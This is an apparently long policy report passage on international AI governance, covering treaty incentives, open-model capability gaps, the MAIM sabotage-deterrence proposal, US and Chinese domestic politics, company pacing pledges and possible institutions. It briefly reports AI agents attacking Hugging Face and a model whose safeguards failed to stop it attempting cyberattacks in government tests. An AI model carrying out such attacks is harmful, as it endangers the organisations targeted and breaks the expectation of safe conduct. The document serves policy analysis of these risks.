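Two states are enough to start an exchange of information. A country that stays out learns less, but its absence doesn't make the exchange less useful to members.

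Common rules need to include the states that regulate the most widely used models, because developers outside the rules could otherwise take customers from those that follow them.

Limits on AI development need wider participation, because an outsider that kept developing AI could overtake the members. The United States and China would have to take part from the start, and enforcement would be much easier if the few places that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment also took part. Other countries would have to join before they could reach the limit themselves, but few seem close. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a South Korean government count of notable AI models from 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

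Who has to take part also depends on the danger. If the main worry is that someone will lose control of the world's most advanced system, an agreement among the leaders in AI covers most of the risk until others catch up. If the worry is that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals, the risk depends on the least careful developer of a capable enough model. Nine countries could require strict safeguards, but if a developer in a tenth publishes its model, criminals in all ten can download it. They can also remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

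### How far behind the other developers are

If the leading developers agree to withhold a dangerous ability, they gain roughly the time it takes other developers to reach it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, and Semafor reported in August that Britain's AI institute had estimated four to seven months.

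Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models. CAISI judged one of these, DeepSeek V4, to be about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a newer Chinese model had "all but erased" the American lead after beating Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in tests of one kind of coding.

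The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 on cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best models. Given 41 known software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so for 20 on average. It completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most reliable models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an agreement meant to prevent misuse, the one successful attack matters more than the average gap, because an attacker can try many times.

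Estimates of the gap also depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. The gap could also change. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

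An agreement that covered only the leaders might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by four to ten months. Defenders could use that time to fix software, but the agreement would not prevent misuse for long.

### Why broad and demanding treaties unravel

If restraint by some countries makes everyone safer, each country would like the others to provide it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows why this makes large, demanding treaties hard to sustain. Each country can either cooperate or not. If $z$ countries cooperate, the payoffs are

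$$\text{outsider: } bz \qquad \text{member: } -c + dz$$

Here $c$ is the cost of cooperating, while $b$ and $d$ are what an outsider and a member gain from each country that cooperates. In one of Barrett's examples there are five countries, $b$ and $d$ are 3, and $c$ is 4:

| Countries cooperating | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
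| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

The five countries get the highest total, 55, if they all cooperate, which gives each of them 11. But a country that left would get 12. The other four could threaten to abandon the treaty in response, but the threat is not credible because they would then get nothing instead of 8 each.

Only a treaty with two members is stable. If one of them left, the other would stop cooperating and both would get nothing. A third country has no reason to join, because its payoff would fall from 6 to 5. With two members, the total payoff across all countries is 22, less than half of what full cooperation would achieve.

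More generally, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above $c/d$. If $b$ and $d$ are 1 and $c$ is 149, a treaty can keep 150 members, but each spends 149 for a net gain of only 1. Because that gain is so small, the remaining members would lose nothing by stopping if one country left, so their threat to stop is credible. Barrett concludes that a treaty can hold nearly every country in the world only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

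This result holds even if every member keeps its promises. Under international law, states are expected to obey the treaties they join, but no rule obliges them to join. Hoffman's team linked enforcement to better results outside trade and finance, and Barrett's theory suggests that an AI treaty would first have to put states that stay out at a disadvantage.

The countries in Barrett's example are identical, but the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, so a treaty between them would cover far more of the problem than the two members in the example do. But countries outside an AI treaty may do worse than free-ride. If one of them could overtake the members, the members would lose much of the benefit of their restraint.

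### How a club changes the result

A club gives its members a benefit that outsiders cannot get. Suppose members of the five-country treaty trade freely in AI chips, and each gains an extra 0.4 for every other member. A third country would still stay out, because it would get 5.8 by joining and 6 by not joining. A fourth would join, because it would get 9.2 instead of 9, and so would a fifth, because it would get 12.6 instead of 12.

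Getting past two members is difficult because, with only three, each would do slightly better by leaving. The countries could solve this by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only once four have joined. After that, all five prefer to be members.

Payments can also help. When a third country joins the original treaty, it loses 1 and each of the two existing members gains 3, so they could easily compensate it. But each country would rather receive such a payment than make one. Deciding who pays is easier when some countries are much richer or care much more about the problem.

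The Montreal Protocol on ozone used both methods. As Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, it provided for a ban on trade in the controlled chemicals between members and outsiders, and rich countries paid the compliance costs of poorer ones, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because a ban would also protect members by making it harder for production to move to countries outside the treaty.

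The Kyoto Protocol on climate change gave countries neither a strong reason to join nor a real penalty for missing their targets. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period required its consent, so it could cancel out the penalty by asking for a generous limit.

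Barrett argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply, and require substantial change, but that improving one often weakens another. For example, governments that face tougher penalties may insist on easier obligations.

If a group of countries agreed to limit AI training, a ban on selling AI chips to non-members might be credible for the same reason as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Members that restrained their own developers would not want chips to go to a country where developers could train models without restrictions. The ban would hardly affect a country that could make or smuggle enough chips.

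### Inducements and penalties in AI

| Measure | Who could apply it | Is it credible? | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to chips and models | Mainly the United States and its chipmaking partners; China for its own models | Yes, if suppliers can't withdraw it suddenly | Good if access is reliable |
| A share of AI's benefits | Countries with the most capable AI | Doubtful unless sharing starts early | Good if the leaders deliver |
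| Security guarantees | Mainly the United States, for its allies | Depends on the alliance | Reassures allies but may alarm rivals |
| Technical help | Any country with skilled testers | Yes, because it is cheap | Usually good |
| Export controls | States in the chip supply chain | Yes, several already use them | Bad, if the target sees them as an attempt to hold it back |
| Trade sanctions | Large economies | Less so as they become more severe | Bad, and may start a trade war |
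| Loss of access to models | Governments of the leading developers | Yes | Encourages users to look elsewhere |
| Sabotage of AI projects | A few powerful states | Disputed | Very bad |

Access to frontier AI is probably the most useful incentive for countries that cannot build it to join, but its value depends on whether they expect the access to last. According to Brookings, an American order in June 2026 required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country that had given up its own AI programme in return for access would have lost that access without warning and had no substitute. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring notice before access is withdrawn, or by letting members stockpile chips.

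**Shared benefits** would matter most between the leaders, but the winner might no longer need to keep its promise to share. Sharing useful systems from the first year would be more convincing than promising a fraction of future wealth.

American security guarantees helped persuade several allies not to build nuclear weapons. A similar promise to defend a country against AI-enabled attacks might make it more willing to accept limits on AI. Such a promise would not help much between Washington and Beijing, since neither would rely on the other for protection.

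Technical help suits governments that want to follow common rules but lack qualified testers. It would not restrain a government that wanted to break those rules.

**Trade sanctions** work best when the country threatening them would gain, or at least lose little, by imposing them. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as Florida citrus fruit, after the United States broke trade rules with its tariffs on steel. Barrett credits this threat with persuading President George W. Bush to drop the steel tariffs. A complete embargo on the United States or China would hurt more, but few governments could afford it, so either country might dismiss the threat. Countries may also reject penalties under an agreement they consider unfair.

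### Threatening a rival's AI projects

A much harsher proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is meant to restrain countries that have not agreed to anything. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published it in 2025. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before the rival could gain sole control of superintelligence and use it to dominate other countries. If each country expects this, none should try to seize such a lead.

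The responses would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains that escalating in steps gives the other country a chance to back down. Under the proposal, countries would also communicate which projects would provoke a response, be more transparent about their data centres, and build them far from cities.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that the danger comes from the AI race, and that countries would consider sabotage with or without its deterrence proposal. It argues that clear warnings and verification would make such conflict less chaotic. It suggests deterring AI research that runs without human involvement, since this research might produce superintelligence within months or years.

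Detection is a serious problem for MAIM. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. The United States might also see China collecting chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for dominance, and a government that expected such a mistake might attack first.

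Hendrycks and Khoja answer that countries don't need an exact line, since ambiguous threats have deterred attacks before. That is true of some attacks, but an attack on a power grid is a recognisable event, whereas AI is automating research gradually. Two governments could easily disagree about whether research has become fully automated.

The threat may also be too weak to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their objection that a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. Unless the attack does further damage, the country may as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project is expensive and would slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal the country's intentions. Their reply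 makes a reasonable case for delay but a less convincing one for lasting restraint.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only a missile strike could still threaten them. But developers need strong security to stop thieves from copying their models. The threat of sabotage could also make countries even less willing to tell inspectors where their chips are.

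Two of the RAND critics have also proposed making countries less afraid of losing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours greater resilience. A government that believed it could survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to race or attack. This approach carries little risk of starting a war, but nobody knows how well a country could protect itself against a much more capable AI.

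### What the other states want

Most countries lead in neither chips nor models. Analysts often call the stronger of these countries "middle powers", though *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance.

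Some middle powers have considerable leverage. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, optics, wafers, memory and other products that the American industry needs. They could refuse to supply a country that broke an agreement. Chatham House recommends that middle powers specialise in parts of the AI supply chain, partly to gain this leverage. Brookings warns against using it as a threat, because the threat would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

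The dependence is mutual. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would leave it exposed to American export rules. Brookings also expects that the United States might respond to an independent coalition with stricter chip licences, tariffs or pressure through military alliances. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that signatories of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether officials would send the letter. The letter's immediate target was China's new AI organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers.

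Developing countries have less to withhold, and many have good reasons to put access before restrictions. A limit on frontier AI could preserve the leaders' advantage and delay tools that might help a country with too few doctors or teachers. Free Chinese models are especially attractive, both for their price and because no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. A ban on publishing powerful models would therefore remove a source of independence as well as a danger. Past environmental treaties suggest that developing countries will accept obligations if richer countries share the cost. They did so under the Montreal Protocol, whereas Barrett says they joined the Kyoto Protocol only because it did not require them to cut emissions.

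There are several proposals for these states to act together:

- Brookings wants middle powers to share large training projects, computing infrastructure and purchasing, while each keeps control of how it uses AI. Europe, Japan and South Korea would be the core. The cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, far more than the funds now available.
- Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths.
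- Some opponents of superintelligence want middle powers to form a coalition that restricts AI trade with every country outside it. An outsider would also face heavier sanctions as its AI research became more dangerous. Their agreement would take effect once members had 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea would easily meet the first condition, but they have only about 9% of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries.

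In *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good*, Dye (2026) doubts that middle powers share enough ideology to sustain a strong coalition. Their interests in AI also differ. A country that sells memory chips gains from the AI boom, while one that only buys AI services may care more about price and reliable access. Middle powers might find it easier to cooperate on a narrow aim, such as guaranteed notice before a supplier cuts off access, than on sanctions against both leaders.

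### A small club or everyone at once?

Scher and colleagues propose a halt whose governing council would at first include only the United States and China. They argue that a small group of parties can respond more quickly, and they expect other states with significant power over AI development to join the council later. This seems the more practical way to start a limit, since most countries are far from being able to break it.

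Universal membership would give the rules more legitimacy and leave fewer places for developers to move to avoid them. But if nearly 200 governments had to agree, the least willing could weaken the rules for everyone. Barrett's theory also suggests that many would prefer to leave the burden to others. Broad membership from the start makes more sense for exchanging information, because it requires states to give up little.

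Countries left out of a small club may see its rules as a way to keep power in a few hands. Barrett describes how Britain angered many governments by raising climate change in the UN Security Council, where a few states dominate, instead of the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. A deal between Washington and Beijing could cause similar resentment, especially if it restricted other countries' chips without offering them anything in return.

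The founders could reduce this problem by publishing the terms for joining at the start and offering reliable access to AI to countries that accept them. They would also need to move quickly. If outside developers are eight months behind, a club that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of free models has about eight months to bring in those developers' governments.

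## What must be true inside the leading countries?

The founders of an AI club can attract other governments only if they can keep their own promises, which depends on politics at home. An American president might agree with China to cap training runs and then lose the vote in the Senate, or win the vote and find that companies ignore the cap. For a commitment to work, the leaders of both countries have to want it, win approval for it and make their companies obey.

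### Bargaining at home and abroad

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other, and also with the legislators, officials, companies and voters whose support they need. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the agreements those groups would accept. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose the Senate will approve an AI agreement only if American inspectors can visit Chinese data centres at least 12 times a year, and China's leaders can persuade their security services to accept up to 15 visits. Any number from 12 to 15 would work. If an election produces a Senate that insists on 20, no deal is possible, even if both presidents still want one. A small win-set (the range of deals that can win approval at home) can also help a negotiator, because a president who can show that the Senate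 will refuse anything below 15 visits may get all 15.

American presidents can choose how to approve an agreement. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a nuclear test ban treaty that President Clinton had signed three years earlier. A president can avoid that vote by making a political commitment, as President Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal, but the next president can abandon it just as easily. Chinese leaders are unlikely to lose a ratification vote. Their bargaining happens earlier and in private, so it is much harder for foreigners to tell what China would accept.

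Jane Vaynman has found that domestic political change can make arms control between rivals more likely. A government that is sure its rival will stay hostile has little reason to test its intentions. New leaders make those intentions less certain, and a monitored agreement is a way to test them. Gorbachev's rise before the 1987 missile treaty fits this explanation. But political change can also end cooperation, as it did with the Geneva talks on AI after the American administration changed.

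### What American developers have asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", meaning to control the speed of AI development once AI does much of the work itself. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, and Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for a slowdown now.

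The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objects that "pacing" could mean almost anything and that the letter gives little evidence for its claims. IFP found mixed evidence on whether AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic's tests suggested that it was, but Epoch AI's tests showed no acceleration as of August. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, which strengthens the employees' case.

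IFP suggests conditional pacing. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. If companies reached that kind of research, it would encourage them to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety research. Companies should find this easier to accept than a general slowdown, because they could keep selling AI. But it would be harder to verify, since inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from permitted work on the same chips.

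Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He worried that AI was accelerating its own development, and that a group of AI agents like the one that had attacked the company Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe if it were more capable. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
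2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second needs government help, partly because competition law limits when rival companies can agree to hold back their products.

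*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the September proposal the day it appeared. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Support from competitors matters because each company has less to lose if the others slow down too. But supporting a slowdown in general is easier than supporting a law that can stop a particular model.

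*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models, including those used only inside a company. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

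Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, supported most of the proposed law but called it far too weak. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious.

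### What the White House has accepted

President Trump has mostly rejected the idea that AI needs limits. In September he called its risks a hoax and efforts to restrict it a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also said that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, the third time in three days that he had argued against AI safety regulation (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

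About two weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence at an event hosted by Trump. The accord asks for four layers of checks on the companies' work, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. It refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it a start, and the Trump adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

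The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This could help international governance, because the United States cannot credibly promise that American companies test their models unless it knows whether they do. But David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's evaluators on the grounds that bank supervisors influence banks because the state can punish banks that ignore them. The same objection applies to the accord, because it is voluntary and the auditors that companies hire under it have no such power behind them.

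The White House had already weakened one safety measure under pressure from industry. A draft executive order in May would have given the government 90 days to review new frontier models before release. PPC Land reported that Trump delayed signing it after industry figures including Sacks objected, and that the order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days. The reviews are voluntary, and the order rejects compulsory licensing.

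Trump agreed to an incident channel with China in the same month that he called the risks of AI a hoax, so his position does not rule out all cooperation. But that channel places very little burden on American developers. It is hard to see why a president who thought the danger was invented would accept a limit, which would burden them heavily.

### Congress and voters

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January (Parekh, 2026, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). They will be able to hold hearings, question companies and set the budget for the government's AI testers. But Trump can veto their laws, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and Democrats would need Republican votes to approve it.

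Some of the basis for common rules already exists. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a 269-page draft of a national law that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released in June. The draft aims to define the most powerful models by compute, using a threshold comparable to the roughly $10^{26}$ operations in South Korean and Chinese rules. A shared threshold would make the three systems easier to connect later, even though the countries did not negotiate it.

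American voters seem to favour safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. But the question did not mention China, and people who accept slower progress in general might reject it if they thought a rival would overtake the United States. The survey also did not show how many people would change their vote over AI, which a member of Congress would want to know before opposing a large company in their district.

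### What China's leaders want

Chinese official texts support human control of AI more consistently than Trump does. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control and for testing based on risk levels. Xi has since repeated the call for human control. In Shanghai in July 2026, he also presented AI as a driver of "shared prosperity and common security".

The two parts of that phrase can conflict. In 2025 the Chinese government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030. A government with those plans may want strong safeguards, but it would probably resist a limit that slowed the economy or made the American lead permanent. The Chinese public might resist such a limit too. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks,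 compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the country's population as a whole, so the real gap may be smaller.

China already has binding rules on AI. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the public, so they would not stop a dangerous system kept inside a laboratory. According to GCSP, the framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has a separate tier for very advanced systems, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents.

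Chinese scholars also question who would write the rules. Dong accepts that frontier AI is dangerous, but argues that American safety terms such as "frontier threshold" have also become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls seem legitimate. When Anthropic first released its Mythos model to selected institutions, Dong thought access depended more on political alliances than on safety records. Beijing sees tests built around closed American models as inseparable from American business interests, while Washington considers Chinese safety promises empty without outside checks.

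Some American proposals are likely to strengthen these suspicions. Amodei wants coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls, and IFP recommends both joint safety guidelines and further measures to extend the American lead. An American can reasonably see these goals as compatible, since a longer lead gives the United States more time to be careful, but it would also be reasonable for a Chinese official to see them as an attempt to keep China behind.

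Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. That may be true of such checks, but Dong favours independent ones that would not expose weights or trade secrets, and would start developing them before the two countries trust each other. Dong does not speak for the government, but the argument at least shows that Chinese experts can publicly support verification without rejecting the official position on human control.

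### Can governments control the companies?

Governments look badly outmatched in spending. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on infrastructure and equipment in 2026. The European Union allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years. The British sum equals about two hours of the cloud companies' projected spending. Chatham House also reports that technology companies spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier.

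But a government can stop a company without spending as much as the company does. The American export-control order of June 2026, for example, cost the government almost nothing to issue. It made Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable AI companies, withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for twenty days by Parekh's count. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials thought the model had similar capabilities.

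The regulators' small budgets matter more when they have to decide which models to stop. Officials who cannot test a model themselves have to rely on what its developer tells them, and may block a safe model or miss a dangerous one. Skilled testers are expensive, but a large state can afford them. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which is about an hour and a half of the same cloud spending.

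The June action also concerned who could use finished models, but an international limit would require control over training and companies' internal use of new models, where officials see much less. Chatham House says governments lack the legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently or compel disclosure. This fairly describes the main American testing body, which still depends on voluntary access, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission both powers.

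China's government can probably intervene more easily. Chatham House refers to the country's "state-directed AI labs", although many of its leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are private companies with their own commercial aims. But the state can stop companies it does not run. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market launch of the financial technology company Ant Group, which was due to be the largest in history, days before trading was to begin. In 2025 they reportedly told technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips.

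The Chinese government's power over companies makes it easier for China to keep a promise, but also to break one in secret. American officials might worry that the Chinese government could order a company to hide a project, and that employees would have little chance to expose it. The United States has a freer press and more independent courts, which could reveal some violations, but its government could run a classified project, so both countries would need inspections.

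### What one company's restraint achieves

Companies can also hold back without being ordered to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors.

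These measures had real benefits for Anthropic's own security, but their estimated effect on the pace of AI is small. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much they would delay later AI systems. Dewi Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
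|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| Wait of 60–90 days for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A waiting period postpones dangerous capabilities for longer because it slows every round in which AI helps to improve AI, though researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one uncertain model of how AI will develop. They fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing.

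Anthropic's 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times links the difference to investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic had listed its shares earlier in November, and they had fallen below their initial price the week before the announcement. A company that waited three months could lose customers to competitors that did not wait. A voluntary wait is useful mainly as a trial that could show regulators how a waiting period works before they apply it to every company.

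### Incumbents and rivals

Critics of AI safety laws often say that the laws protect the companies that propose them, because large developers can afford lawyers and auditors that smaller competitors cannot. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking regulation for its own advantage. Karpf also does not trust the industry to restrain itself, and points out that Amodei's concerns did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. But Karpf concludes that the state should have real power over the companies, which is an argument for stronger rules.

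A high threshold would protect most small companies. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes 28 million hours of H100 time and costs about $56 million at $2 an hour. Few startups spend that much on one model. The objection has some force for those that do, because $5 million a year for audits would add about 9% to the cost of such a run, while a company that spends billions would hardly notice it. Governments could reduce this burden by paying the evaluators. A waiting period, by contrast, should hurt the leader most, because it delays the use of the most capable models and gives other companies time to catch up.

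Limits on American companies could also help China, and this objection is harder to answer. If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind, as one estimate cited by Finke suggests, a law that delayed American progress by two months would cut the lead to about five months, and a five-month delay would cut it to about two. Chinese progress might slow too, because much of it comes from American ideas, but an American government could not count on that.

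The United States could adopt modest limits without waiting for China, and would gain practical experience with rules it might later ask China to accept. Longer limits would need either China's participation or a president and Congress willing to give up the US lead.

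## What kind of institutions would be needed?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, experts would have to judge whether the limit was still low enough, inspectors would have to visit data centres, and someone would have to decide who was right when one government accused the other of cheating. No international body does these jobs for AI today.

### Which body suits which task

The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and seven models they could follow. Most of the models come from organisations in other fields. The review does not estimate costs, so the costs in the last column of this table are only a rough guide.

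| Model | Main task | Example | Powers needed | Money and expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Assessing risk | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Access to companies' data | Low cost; scientists from many fields |
| Political consensus | Agreeing on aims | G7 | Only the ability to bring governments together | Low cost; diplomats |
| Policy coordination | Setting rules | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Adopting standards and auditing governments | Moderate cost; engineers and lawyers |
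| Enforcement | Checking compliance | IAEA | Entering sites and demanding records | High cost; inspectors and chip specialists |
| Stabilisation | Responding to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Requiring members to report quickly | Moderate cost; technical staff always on duty |
| Joint research | Developing safer AI | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Control over its own computers and models | Very high cost; leading AI researchers |
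| Distribution | Sharing benefits | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Deciding who gets access and on what terms | High cost; local partners |

A scientific panel for AI would have to work much faster than the IPCC, whose main reports come out every six to seven years. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains that thousands of scientists contribute to these reports, and experts and governments review several drafts. This process builds trust in the results, but an AI report written that way would be out of date before it appeared. Klein and Patrick suggest several smaller panels, like the three that advise the Montreal Protocol, and constant monitoring for new dangers. The UN's new AI panel reports every year, but even that may be too slow when the length of tasks AI can complete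 is growing about tenfold a year.

ICAO is a useful example for setting rules. It audits governments rather than airlines, publishes the safety results and keeps the security results confidential among its members. If an airline breaks the rules, all members should keep it out of their airspace. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an organisation that would certify countries in a similar way, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Because each country would regulate its own companies, foreigners would learn fewer secrets. This makes the plan easier to accept but less useful between rivals, since the United States and China would each have to trust the other's regulator to report honestly.

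An institution needs more power to check compliance. Many writers want an "IAEA for AI", and OpenAI's founders and the UN Secretary-General have supported the idea. But the IAEA took 40 years to acquire its main powers. States founded it in 1957, agreed on its first inspection rules in 1961, gave it a leading role through the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and strengthened its inspections with an Additional Protocol in 1997.

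*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports another objection, that countries disagree about the risks of AI, whereas they were united in their response to the bombing of Hiroshima. This exaggerates the unity of the 1940s, since the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed. Rival states did gradually build an inspectorate, the IAEA, but that is encouraging only if AI develops slowly enough for them to do so again.

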